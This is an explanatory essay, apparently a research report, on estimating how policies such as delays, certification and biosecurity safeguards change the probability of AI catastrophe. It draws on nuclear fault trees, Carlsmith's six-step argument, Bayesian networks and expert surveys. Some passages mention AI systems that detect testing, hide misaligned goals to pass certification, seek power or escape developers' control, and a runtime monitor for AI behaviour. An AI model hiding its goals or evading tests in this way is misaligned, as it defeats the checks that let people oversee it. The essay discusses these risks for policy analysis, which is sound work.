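A policy that postpones a transition removes its risk from every horizon that ends before the new date. Suppose a transition with a 20% risk of catastrophe would come in 2030, and a policy moves it to 2040. The 20% is invented, but the dates match those in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by ten years.

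| Risk of the transition in 2040 | Policy effect by 2035 | Policy effect by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | −20 points | −5 points |
| 20% | −20 points | 0 |
| 25% | −20 points | +5 points |

In the first case, the policy removes all the risk by 2035 and a quarter of it by 2050. In the other two, it removes just as much risk by 2035, but it has no lasting benefit in one and does harm in the other. Respondents to a survey with a 2035 horizon would give all three policies the same score, even if they knew exactly what would happen in 2040.

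Delay is still worth something when the eventual risk stays the same, because everyone who would have died in 2030 lives at least ten years longer. But a legislator who hears that a treaty "eliminates the risk by 2035" will probably think it does more than delay the risk. An estimate for a delaying policy therefore needs a time horizon that extends past the postponed transition, or a separate figure for the risk of the transition.

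### What has to happen during the delay

Delay lowers the eventual risk only if people use the time to make the transition safer, for example by finding better ways to control AI systems, building tests that detect dangerous ones, or setting up institutions able to stop a release. How much they achieve may depend on when the delay comes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects moderate progress in safety before the critical system exists, because researchers have to work on weaker precursors without knowing how that system will be built. Once they have it, he expects very fast progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for perhaps a year, and then diminishing returns. On that schedule, a one-year pause just before deployment would improve safety more than the same pause several years earlier.

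Bostrom assumes this schedule rather than measuring it. It depends on researchers being able to study the finished system safely while it is confined, and on developers waiting when a competitor may be close behind. He also models periodic safety tests, which help because developers can release a system early if it keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing. He notes that the tests are of little use unless decision makers act on the results.

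His recommended delays, often months or a few years, answer a different question from the one about policy effects. He counts only the interests of people already alive, and treats their deaths from ageing and disease as a cost of waiting, because superintelligence might cure them. Those deaths are not part of the probability of catastrophe. Other catastrophes during the wait are, if the estimate covers them. Let h be their yearly hazard and p(d) the chance that the transition goes well after a delay of d years. The chance of getting safely to the other side is then

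exp(−h × d) × p(d)

Waiting raises this product only while p's proportional growth rate exceeds h, a rule Bostrom reports from earlier work. In the invented example, p rises from 80% to 85% over ten years, or about 0.6% a year. The delay lowers the total risk from 20% to 16.7% if the other hazards come to 0.2% a year, but raises it to 23% if they come to 1% a year.

This comparison assumes that superintelligence would end the other hazards. If nuclear war would be just as likely after a successful transition as before it, the world faces that hazard whether or not it waits, and over a long enough horizon the case against waiting mostly disappears. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, Bostrom judged at the time that the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the transition risk from AI. That judgement favours delay,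 but nearly advanced AI may make the years of waiting more dangerous than he supposed.

Delay can also make the transition itself more dangerous, and Bostrom lists several ways this could happen. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and lead people to refuse a later one that would have helped. Development may move to less scrupulous companies, less cooperative states or military programmes. Chips and algorithms may keep improving while a ban holds back the training of new models, so developers can make a sudden leap when it ends, with no experience of the stages in between. An agreement that collapses might also leave its members racing faster than before. Bostrom doesn't put probabilities on any of these, so they show only that it is uncertain whether delay would raise or lower the risk.

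Some forecasters have estimated the risk as a function of when advanced AI arrives. In *Forecasting thread* (2022), Eli Lifland (elifland) noted that earlier surveys had not asked for this, and gave his own figures for existential catastrophe from AI depending on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. His post did not define AGI, which here means AI that can do most of what people can do.

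| Arrival of AGI | Chance of arrival then | Risk of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

The risks average about 50% when weighted by the chances of arrival. Lifland called the figures a very rough translation of his intuitions. He thought extra time would help most in worlds where researchers solve the problem through hard technical work without much help from governments. He was unsure whether later arrival would help at all if success depended on governments and companies coordinating, because the leading developers might be less concerned about safety by then.

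These forecasts are conditional, so a treaty that delayed AGI would not necessarily reduce the risk by the 5 percentage points between rows. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a research note whose authors describe it as rough, gives three reasons to expect a lower risk of AI takeover if advanced AI comes later: society will have put more resources into prevention, it will know more, and AI abilities will probably grow more slowly once AI automates AI research. Slower growth helps because many safety methods use weaker, trusted models to check stronger ones, which works less well when the gap between them is large.

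A delay could bring extra resources and knowledge whatever its cause, but the slower growth is partly a selection effect. If AI arrives late because improving it is hard, that difficulty also slows later progress, whereas a treaty leaves the difficulty unchanged and may allow unused computing power to build up. Forethought also notes that present AI systems might be unusually safe because they learn from human writing, and that a later kind might lack this advantage. The 15% in the invented example therefore can't be taken from Lifland's figures or Forethought's reasons, and has to come from an estimate of what a particular delay would produce.

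### If the danger never ends

The temporary rule lost about half of its effect between ten and 75 years because the danger continued, and over a long enough future it would lose almost all of its effect. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad uses this point to challenge the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value because so many future lives depend on it.

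In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The total value of all future centuries, each weighted by the chance of surviving to its end, is v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries, because people are unlikely to last much longer, while at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

If a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and doesn't change the risk in later centuries, it raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus everything expected after it, so the gain is f × r × v/r, or f × v. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, and halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of reaching a future worth fifty, so both are worth half a century.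 Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century.

Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth less when the danger is greater, falling from half a century when the risk is 2% to a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. This runs against the common intuition that the value of prevention rises with the danger. Lasting policies are worth more, but not enormously more. Thorstad calculates that cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, from 20% to 18%, is worth five ninths of a century.

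Toby Ord's view of history suggests a reply. In an interview with Andy Fitch on the Los Angeles Review of Books' blog, Ord says he believes humanity is in the most dangerous period it will ever encounter. If the risk falls for good after this period, a policy that helps humanity survive it protects everything that follows. Thorstad calculates the value of a policy that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a 20% risk per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% per century afterwards. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, the policy is worth 16 centuries. If it lasts ten, the policy is worth 2.8, and if it lasts fifty, only 0.1, because humanity would probably not reach safety whatever it did now.

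Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die within the year, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall as far or as soon as the reply requires. Appeals to growing human wisdom give few details. An economic model in which richer societies buy more safety assumes that societies allocate resources optimally and that consumption creates the risk, whereas most people worried about existential risk blame technology. But he sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for instance by giving control of civilisation to a single entity able to manage other risks. That omission matters a great deal for AI policy, because if the main danger is one transition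 within a few decades, and a well-controlled superintelligence would then suppress the other risks, the dangerous period is short and his cap does not apply.

The second condition is demanding. A risk of 0.1% a century is about 0.001% a year. Persbo's figure for a large nuclear exchange is about ninety times higher, although most such exchanges would not end humanity. No one has evidence that AI would bring the total risk down that far. The dispute also does not change policy effects over ordinary horizons. A law that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2050 from 20% to 15% does so whatever happens in later centuries, and for most people alive today that would be reason enough to want it.

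### When the arrival date moves

All of these calculations depend on a date for the transition, and forecasts of that date have swung widely. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, expectations of early AGI spread in late 2024 and early 2025, then reversed in the second half of 2025. By January 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, put superintelligence at about 2034, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian news report. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for AI that replaces a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

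Three months later the group changed its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

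Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. They infer that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Even their fastest model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though not always as far. One researcher raised their probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

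An estimate of a policy's effect that assumes a transition in 2030 needs to be redone for a transition in 2027, even if the policy is the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law takes effect at the start of 2028 and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15% if the transition happens after that. If the chance of a transition before 2028 is 10%, the law lowers the risk by 0.9 × 5, or 4.5 percentage points. If that chance is 50%, the law lowers the risk by only 2.5 points. A measure that companies could adopt within weeks would keep its full effect, and it might matter more if an earlier transition is more dangerous because people are less prepared.

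The baseline risk also depends on when AGI is expected to arrive. Lifland's 2022 table gave AGI a 9% chance of arriving before 2030. Moving all of the probability to 2025–2030, while keeping his estimate of the risk from AGI arriving in that period, raises the overall risk from 50% to 60%. The increase is larger over a short horizon, because the risk of catastrophe by 2030 includes the risk from a transition in 2027 but not from one in 2034.

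For a policy that delays superintelligence, the length of the delay matters as well as its end date. Delaying superintelligence until 2040 takes ten years of restraint if it would otherwise arrive in 2030, and thirteen if it would otherwise arrive in 2027. The three extra years come at the start, when governments have had the least time to reach agreements. Forecasts may move later again, as they did in 2025, so an analyst can calculate the policy's effect for several arrival dates and weight each result by the probability of that date. Mowshowitz also considers different dates when judging plans, and rejects those that need more time than 2027 allows and those that fail if the crucial events come later.

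## Models that trace a policy through a chain of causes

The worked examples so far used an assumed reduction in risk from a law. To work out that reduction, an analyst can break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each, and ask which of those probabilities the law would change. Engineers have done this for decades with nuclear reactors, where they can count many of the failures that lead up to an accident. Models of AI catastrophe use similar arithmetic but rely on far fewer such counts.

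### How a nuclear regulator estimates a rule's effect

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants to know whether a proposed safety rule would prevent enough harm to justify its cost. The outcome it usually estimates is core damage, meaning damage to a reactor's fuel that could release enough radioactive material to affect public health. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis* gives estimates for 61 American reactors, published in 2016, that run from about 4 to 100 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years, with a mean of about 50. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.)

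An analyst begins with an event tree, which starts from something going wrong, such as the loss of power from the grid, and branches on whether each system that should respond works. For each system, a fault tree then traces its failure back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The NRC adds up the frequencies of the sequences that end in core damage to get the total core damage frequency.

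Together the trees yield a list of minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause core damage. Here is an invented one. A plant loses grid power once in 50 years, each of its two backup diesel generators fails to start 5% of the time, and if both fail, operators are too slow to restore power 20% of the time. The frequency is

0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.00001, or 10 accidents per million reactor-years.

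A rule that halved each generator's failure rate would cut this to 2.5, a fall of 75%. But contaminated fuel could disable both generators at once. If that happens in 0.2% of emergencies, it adds a second cut set that causes 8 accidents per million reactor-years, which the rule does not affect. The total then falls from 18 to 10.5, or by 42%. In general, the rule's effect is the total frequency of all cut sets before the rule minus the total after it.

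NRC staff compare the result with thresholds in the *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. If a rule would prevent at least 100 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years, they proceed to a cost-benefit analysis as a high priority. If it would prevent between 10 and 100, a manager decides whether to proceed, taking into account how likely the containment building is to fail. If it would prevent fewer than 10, they normally stop.

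To price the benefit, NRC staff multiply the fall in accident frequency by the radiation dose that an accident would give the surrounding population, and then by a dollar value per unit of dose. The dose is measured in person-rem, the sum of the doses that individuals receive. One NRC analysis of filtered vents for reactors used $2,000 per person-rem and, in an adjusted version, $4,000. If each accident caused a dose of a million person-rem (an invented figure), preventing 26 accidents per million reactor-years would be worth $104,000 per reactor-year at the higher value. Staff discount future years, multiply by the number of reactors, add the value of avoided property damage and harm to workers, and compare the total with the rule's costs. If companies are already taking some of the precautions voluntarily, staff calculate the benefit twice, with and without the assumption that they will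 continue.

The figure of 26 was the NRC's actual objective for its 1988 station blackout rule, which required reactors to be able to cope with a loss of all alternating-current power. Raughley, of the agency's research office, later compared the rule's expected and actual effects, and the NRC concluded that the mean reduction in risk was consistent with the objective. Nobody could have confirmed this by counting accidents, because across about 100 reactors the rule would prevent one core-damage accident roughly every 370 years. The evaluators could instead look at frequent events, such as generators failing to start. A separate NRC study of 103 plants used generator performance records to re-estimate blackout risk, found it lower than earlier estimates, and attributed part of the improvement to better generators.

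Even here, estimating what a proposed rule will achieve takes judgement. According to the NRC's appendix, the failure rates before a rule typically come from records, "leaving only engineering judgment for arriving at adjusted-case values" (the rates after the rule). Past analyses have used error factors of 5 to 10 or more. With a factor of 5, a best estimate of 26 would have a range of about 5 to 130.

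### What AI lacks by comparison

Failure rates are harder to estimate for AI systems than for a diesel generator, which an inspector can start a thousand times to count the failures. Nobody has records of a thousand dangerous AI systems trying to escape their developers' control. Laboratory tests supply some counts, but these may not hold outside the laboratory, since models can often detect that they are being tested. Developers also replace AI models within months, often before anyone has measured how the old ones fail, whereas reactor designs stay in service for decades.

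Engineers know a good deal about which systems have to fail before a reactor's fuel melts, but there is no agreed list of the conditions sufficient for an AI catastrophe. Also, unlike a failing generator, an attacker can look for the weakest point in a plant's defences, and an AI system with harmful goals might do the same.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, examined whether AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070. He divided this kind of catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability. His argument concerns systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand the strategic situation they are in.

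| Step | Probability if all earlier steps happen | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems, which behave as intended, are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still seem worth deploying | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful, high-impact ways | 65% | 13.5% |
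| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022, and AI has since advanced so far that the first two steps look close to certain. Setting both to 100% and leaving the other steps unchanged gives an overall estimate of 9.9%.

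The structure is still useful for thinking about policy. If a law halves the probability of one step and leaves the others unchanged, it halves the total probability. Two people who disagree about the other five steps can therefore agree on the relative reduction from the law, though not on the absolute reduction.

Others built Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program for diagramming and calculating decisions, so users can replace his probabilities with their own. The MTAIR project (Modeling Transformative AI Risks), which published a summary report in 2022, used the same program to connect many more hypotheses, including ones about how fast AI would improve and whether trained systems would acquire unintended goals. It mainly mapped where researchers disagree. Policymakers can use such a map to see which disputes matter for an estimate, but the probabilities in both models come from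 people's judgement.

### How a policy enters a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Each node stands for something that may or may not happen, and arrows run from causes to their effects. Each node has a table giving its probability for each combination of its direct causes, so a node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities.

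*AMTAIR*, a thesis on using language models to convert written arguments into such networks, begins with a lawn. It rains on 20% of days. The sprinkler runs on 1% of rainy days and 40% of dry ones. The grass is wet 99% of the time with both rain and sprinkler, 90% with the sprinkler alone, 80% with rain alone, and 1% with neither. Working through the four combinations gives a 45% chance of wet grass. A ban on sprinklers sets the sprinkler's probability to zero and leaves the rest of the network alone, and the chance falls to 17%. (Merely seeing that the sprinkler is off gives 24%, because it is off more often when it rains, the same distinction that separates a policy's effect from a conditional forecast.)

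A ban changes a probability already in the network. The thesis describes two other ways to represent a policy. A mandatory review board might need a new node, with one arrow leading to it from the developer's plans and another leading from it to the decision to release. Where enforcement is uncertain, the analyst can enter a range for the probability, such as 0.1 to 0.3, and report a range of results.

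The thesis's main policy example is a rule requiring developers to obtain a safety certificate before deploying an AI system. The example uses a network of 23 nodes built from Carlsmith's report. In that network, the probability that a developer deploys a misaligned system is 0.7, which is not one of Carlsmith's six probabilities. Certification lowers it to between 0.1 and 0.2, and the risk of existential catastrophe drops from about 5% to about 1.2%.

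The arithmetic roughly works. If all the risk passes through the deployment of misaligned systems, it should fall in the same proportion as the probability of deployment:

5% × 0.1/0.7 = 0.7%

5% × 0.2/0.7 = 1.4%

So 1.2% is within the range, towards the upper end. But the thesis describes certification as 80–90% effective, which would reduce 0.7 to between 0.07 and 0.14, for a total risk of 0.5% to 1.0%. The values of 0.1 and 0.2 appear to come from subtracting the effectiveness from 1, which assumes that every misaligned system would otherwise be deployed.

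A bigger problem is that the thesis assumes the 80–90% effectiveness figure. It refers to similar regulations in other domains but does not name any. The model carries this assumption through to the final answer, so it gives no evidence about how well certification works. If certification were assumed to be 30% effective, the same calculation would give a risk of 3.5%. The estimate that regulation "might reduce risk by 75%±15%" nearly restates the input, though the thesis presents it as progress from a vague claim that regulation would help. NRC staff also rely on judgement at this point in their calculation, but they apply it to parts whose past failure rates they know, and they can check later whether the parts improved.

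### Reading probabilities out of prose

Other inputs come from texts that often contain no numbers. The thesis *AMTAIR* tests how much the result depends on the reader by having two people independently turn the same paper into a network. That paper, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), describes how present-day AI might add to existential risk. The two readers agreed almost perfectly on the main causes and how they were connected, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points, for example on the chance of nuclear conflict if political decision-making were compromised. The thesis suggests that a reader could reasonably turn the paper's claim that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" into any probability from 0.4 to 0.7.

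This test used only two readers and one paper, but a gap of that size matters. If the probability of one link in a chain could be 0.4 or 0.7, the estimated absolute reduction in risk from a policy that acts on another link varies by a factor of 1.75. The relative reduction stays the same, which is a reason to trust it somewhat more when a model's numbers come from interpretation.

Automation adds its own errors. The thesis's software processed the paper in under two minutes, while each reader took four to six hours. But an excerpt from its version of Carlsmith's argument puts the probability that humanity loses power at 20.8%, which is the product of his first three steps. Carlsmith's own figure for this probability is 5.4%. The excerpt also gives a 95% chance that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe, which implies a total risk of nearly 20%, yet it lists the total as 5%. An analyst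 who tested a policy on this network could get very different answers depending on which of the inconsistent numbers the software used.

### When one step changes another

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. Carlsmith defined his that way, but a policy can change the later probabilities by changing which cases reach those steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers would deploy 100 misaligned systems. Eighty are crude, each with a 0.02% chance of causing a catastrophe, and twenty are good at hiding their goals, each with a 0.2% chance. A certification test stops 76 of the crude systems and 9 of the others, or 85% in all. The expected number of catastrophes falls from 0.056 to about 0.023, a cut of only 59%, because most of the systems that pass are the more dangerous kind. A model that lowered the probability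 of deployment by 85% and left the later probabilities unchanged would overstate the benefit.

Steps can also share a cause. *Discussion*, the thesis's chapter on objections, gives the example of a research culture that influences both how fast AI abilities advance and how much developers invest in safety. It recommends either adding the shared cause to the network as its own node or calculating how much the answer could change under different assumptions about the connection. The calculation requires estimating fewer probabilities than adding a node does, and it may show that the model cannot determine which of two policies is better.

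### Pathways the model leaves out

Even for nuclear power, one of the most thoroughly studied technologies in the world, risk estimates can be much too low when they leave out causes. Many estimates of the risk of core damage cover only causes inside the plant, such as equipment failures. In a comparison in the NRC's guidelines, totals that also include external events, such as earthquakes and high winds, are between 1.2 and 12 times as high, and 3.2 times as high on average.

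For AI policy, the important omissions are pathways to catastrophe that the policy does not affect. The certification example assumes that all the risk comes from systems deployed after the certificate would be required. But a developer might use a dangerous system internally before seeking a certificate, or a thief might steal it. If these pathways account for one percentage point of the 5% risk, certification lowers the total to 1.6–2.1%, not 0.7–1.4%. If they instead add a point to the original 5%, certification lowers the risk by the same number of percentage points, but by a smaller proportion of the total.

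Statisticians distinguish parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers in a model, from structural uncertainty, which is doubt about which causes and arrows belong in it. An analyst can explore parameter uncertainty by varying the numbers, but this will never reveal a missing pathway, so exploring structural uncertainty requires a different model. The *AMTAIR* thesis proposes testing the same policy in networks built from several experts' arguments to see whether it helps in all of them or only under one expert's assumptions. This is a sensible test, but experts who have read the same literature may leave out the same pathways.

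A policy can itself change the causal structure. The NRC warns that its formula for the change in accident frequency works only if the old list of cut sets remains valid, because a new safety system can create new combinations of failures. Bayesian networks are also limited because their arrows cannot form a loop, so a standard network has difficulty representing a rule that slows one developer, encourages a rival to speed up, and so leads to pressure to weaken the rule. *Discussion* acknowledges that such networks lose feedback loops and suggests using other kinds of model alongside them. Companies' and governments' reactions to a rule can be large enough to need a separate analysis.

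*Discussion* also responds to the objection that exact probabilities give false confidence. It argues that the 5% is a probability given Carlsmith's assumptions, and that people who say "highly likely" are also using probabilities, only less openly. Both points are fair, and an explicit model is easier to criticise than an intuition. But a legislator needs to know the policy's effect in the real world, so she still has to judge how likely the model is to be right.

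### What an average can hide

A single figure for the risk can hide wide disagreement about each step. *Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeatedly combined different people's estimates for Carlsmith's steps at random. Most combinations gave a much lower risk than the average, because a few with high values at every step pulled the average up.

In a hypothetical example of this, an argument has three steps. The analyst thinks the right probability for each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and her uncertainty about each step is independent of the others.

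| Steps with a 90% probability | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

The mean risk is 12.5%, the same as if she had put every step at 50%. But there is a 50% chance that the true figure is below 1%, and a 12.5% chance that it is above 70%. She doesn't know which case she is in, so 12.5% is still the right probability for her to use in a decision.

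The spread matters more when she evaluates a policy. A rule that halves the risk in seven of the eight cases but not in the worst one would lower the mean by only 1.7 percentage points, while a rule that halves the risk only in the worst case would lower the mean by 4.6 points. Safety tests that work well on moderately difficult problems but fail on the hardest ones are like the first rule, so estimating their effect from an average case would overstate it.

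The mean risk also changes if the uncertainties are correlated. For example, all three steps might depend on how hard it is to control advanced AI, so that their probabilities are equally likely to be all 90% or all 10%. The analyst's estimate for each step is still 50%, but the mean risk is 36.5%, nearly three times the 12.5% it would be if the uncertainties were independent.

### Models that start from other data

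More recent work has tried to give such models better inputs. In 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that start from AI systems' scores on benchmark tests of hacking skill. Experts estimated how a given score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. SaferAI also used language models to simulate experts, and combined the estimates by random sampling. A policy could affect any of these factors. Safeguards that turn away unskilled users, for instance, would reduce the number of attackers. The models' main weakness is that they rely on expert judgement to link scores to real attacks, though attacks are frequent enough that analysts could check some of those judgements against later incidents.

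Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, are concerned with catastrophes that nobody has yet thought of. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Repeating the exercise would gradually move events from the unimagined to the imagined. Their starting point is a standard insurance model in which harmful events arrive at random at some average rate and each causes a random loss. The total loss by time t is

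X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the loss from one of them.

A policy can change how often events happen or how large the losses are. In an invented example, events happen once every two years on average and 2% of them are catastrophic, so the hazard rate for catastrophe is 1% a year. A rule that prevents half of all events, including half of the catastrophic ones, cuts this to 0.5%. If none of the prevented events would have been catastrophic, the number of incidents would fall just as much, but the hazard rate would stay at 1%.

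This approach uses scenarios and underwriters' estimates as data. As a precedent, Carpenter and colleagues cite a US government programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Insurers can do that because they know which buildings and workers they cover. But in the request that Carpenter and colleagues quote, insurers have to estimate only their losses if the bomb goes off, not the probability that it will. The precedent therefore gives more support to estimating how large the losses would be than how often catastrophes would happen, and a policy meant to prevent catastrophes has to change how often they happen.

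*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitor for a single AI system in operation. The monitor continuously tracks the system's inputs and actions, predicts what should come next, and treats departures from its predictions as evidence that something has gone wrong. It divides the risk among the system's datasets, hardware and models, and gives each a maximum, or risk budget. To help the monitor connect behaviour with causes, its developers would train it on records from controlled experiments, audits and investigated incidents.

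In CENTRY, "regulation" means intervening on one of those components when its estimated risk rises, such as by restricting a dataset or limiting computing resources, rather than passing a law. Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm, so a 1% chance of a million deaths counts the same as 10,000 certain deaths. They say that their division of risk among components is not a claim about causes. A monitor of this kind might show whether limiting one system's computing resources makes its behaviour less alarming. To estimate how a law requiring such limits would change the probability of catastrophe, an analyst would also need to know how many dangerous systems the law would cover and how often the behaviour it prevents would have led to disaster.

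## What experts estimate when asked about specific policies

Using a causal model requires someone to judge how much a policy would change each step. In expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people, researchers can instead ask a panel directly how likely the catastrophe is with and without the policy. They have asked such questions of two panels on AI and one on nuclear war, and the nuclear panel is a useful comparison.

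### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

In the more specific of the two AI studies, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The median expert said 0.3%.

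Participants then gave new forecasts assuming AI had acquired a particular ability. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus.

Next, the researchers added three safeguards to the influenza scenario: private weights, protection against jailbreaks, and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders in the major economies. With these measures in place, the median expert put the risk at 0.4%.

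By these estimates, the safeguards lower the total risk of such an epidemic that year by 0.85 percentage points, a relative reduction of 68%. They also remove almost 90% of the risk added by AI, which had raised the original 0.3% by 0.95 points.

The measures would stop an attacker at different points. Jailbreak protection depends on keeping the weights private, because anyone who can download them can retrain the model to give dangerous instructions. DNA screening applies later, when an attacker with instructions tries to get material, so it could stop someone who got help from a stolen model. The 0.4% estimate is for all the measures together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes.

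These forecasts assume that AI already has the ability, but a legislator voting in advance has to allow for futures in which it doesn't. The figures limit how likely the experts can have thought those with the ability were. If the risk is 1.25% in futures where AI has the ability, and can't be below zero in the others, then an overall risk of 0.3% means the probability that AI has it is at most 0.3/1.25, or 24%. By preventing AI-assisted attacks in those futures, the safeguards would lower the overall risk for 2028 by at most 0.24 × 0.85, or about 0.2 percentage points. DNA screening might also prevent some epidemics in the other futures. The limit is rough because this calculation treats medians from separate questions as one person's beliefs.

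The estimate also reflects what the experts expected at the time. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched a group of top virologists on the troubleshooting test, years before most participants thought any model would. For a law passed now, the risk without safeguards may be closer to the higher figures, and the reduction may be closer to 0.85 points.

The 1.25% may be too low a baseline for another reason. If the experts gave that figure without assuming that the safeguards were absent, it averages over futures with and without them. If, for illustration, the experts thought the safeguards had a 50% chance of being adopted, the risk without them would be 2.1%, because 1.25% is the average of 2.1% and 0.4%. The safeguards would then lower the risk by 1.7 percentage points, twice the difference between the two published figures.

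### A package of unspecified measures

Saeri and colleagues asked a much broader question in a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, panel members answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Their study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the kinds of risk they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030.

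The panel made one set of estimates for business as usual and another for "pragmatic mitigations", a scenario in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The table gives the panel's average probability of the catastrophic level, which includes harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

| Kind of risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
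|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that can do things such as deceive people, design weapons or spread copies of themselves. "Competitive dynamics" refers to races in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five still had more than a 10% chance, and none fell below 5%.

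Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short. They worried that a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor experts on a number whose practical meaning nobody knew. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different packages. One may have pictured a voluntary code of conduct, and another a compulsory licence for every large model. If so, the 12% is an average over different policies, not an estimate of any particular policy's effect. The survey also didn't ask which measures would work.

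The wording also assumes some success, since experts asked to imagine "cost-effective" efforts can hardly answer that they achieve nothing. The answers therefore suggest how much a sensible response would help, but not whether governments would produce one. The business-as-usual scenario excludes every new measure that companies and governments would have adopted anyway, so the gap between the scenarios is probably larger than the effect of any single law.

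The largest percentage-point falls were among risks with high initial estimates. Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons: experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already have begun, or a high estimate may have more room to fall. They can't distinguish between these reasons with their study design.

Competitive dynamics started lower than power centralisation but fell by almost 10 points, compared with 7, so starting levels do not explain every difference in the table. One expert suggested that power centralisation may be the hardest risk to reduce, because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to profit from it. Competitive dynamics may be easier to regulate, because a rule that binds all competitors lets each developer slow down without falling behind. The difference may also be partly noise, since the groups of experts who rated the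 two risks only partly overlapped and each business-as-usual figure has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points.

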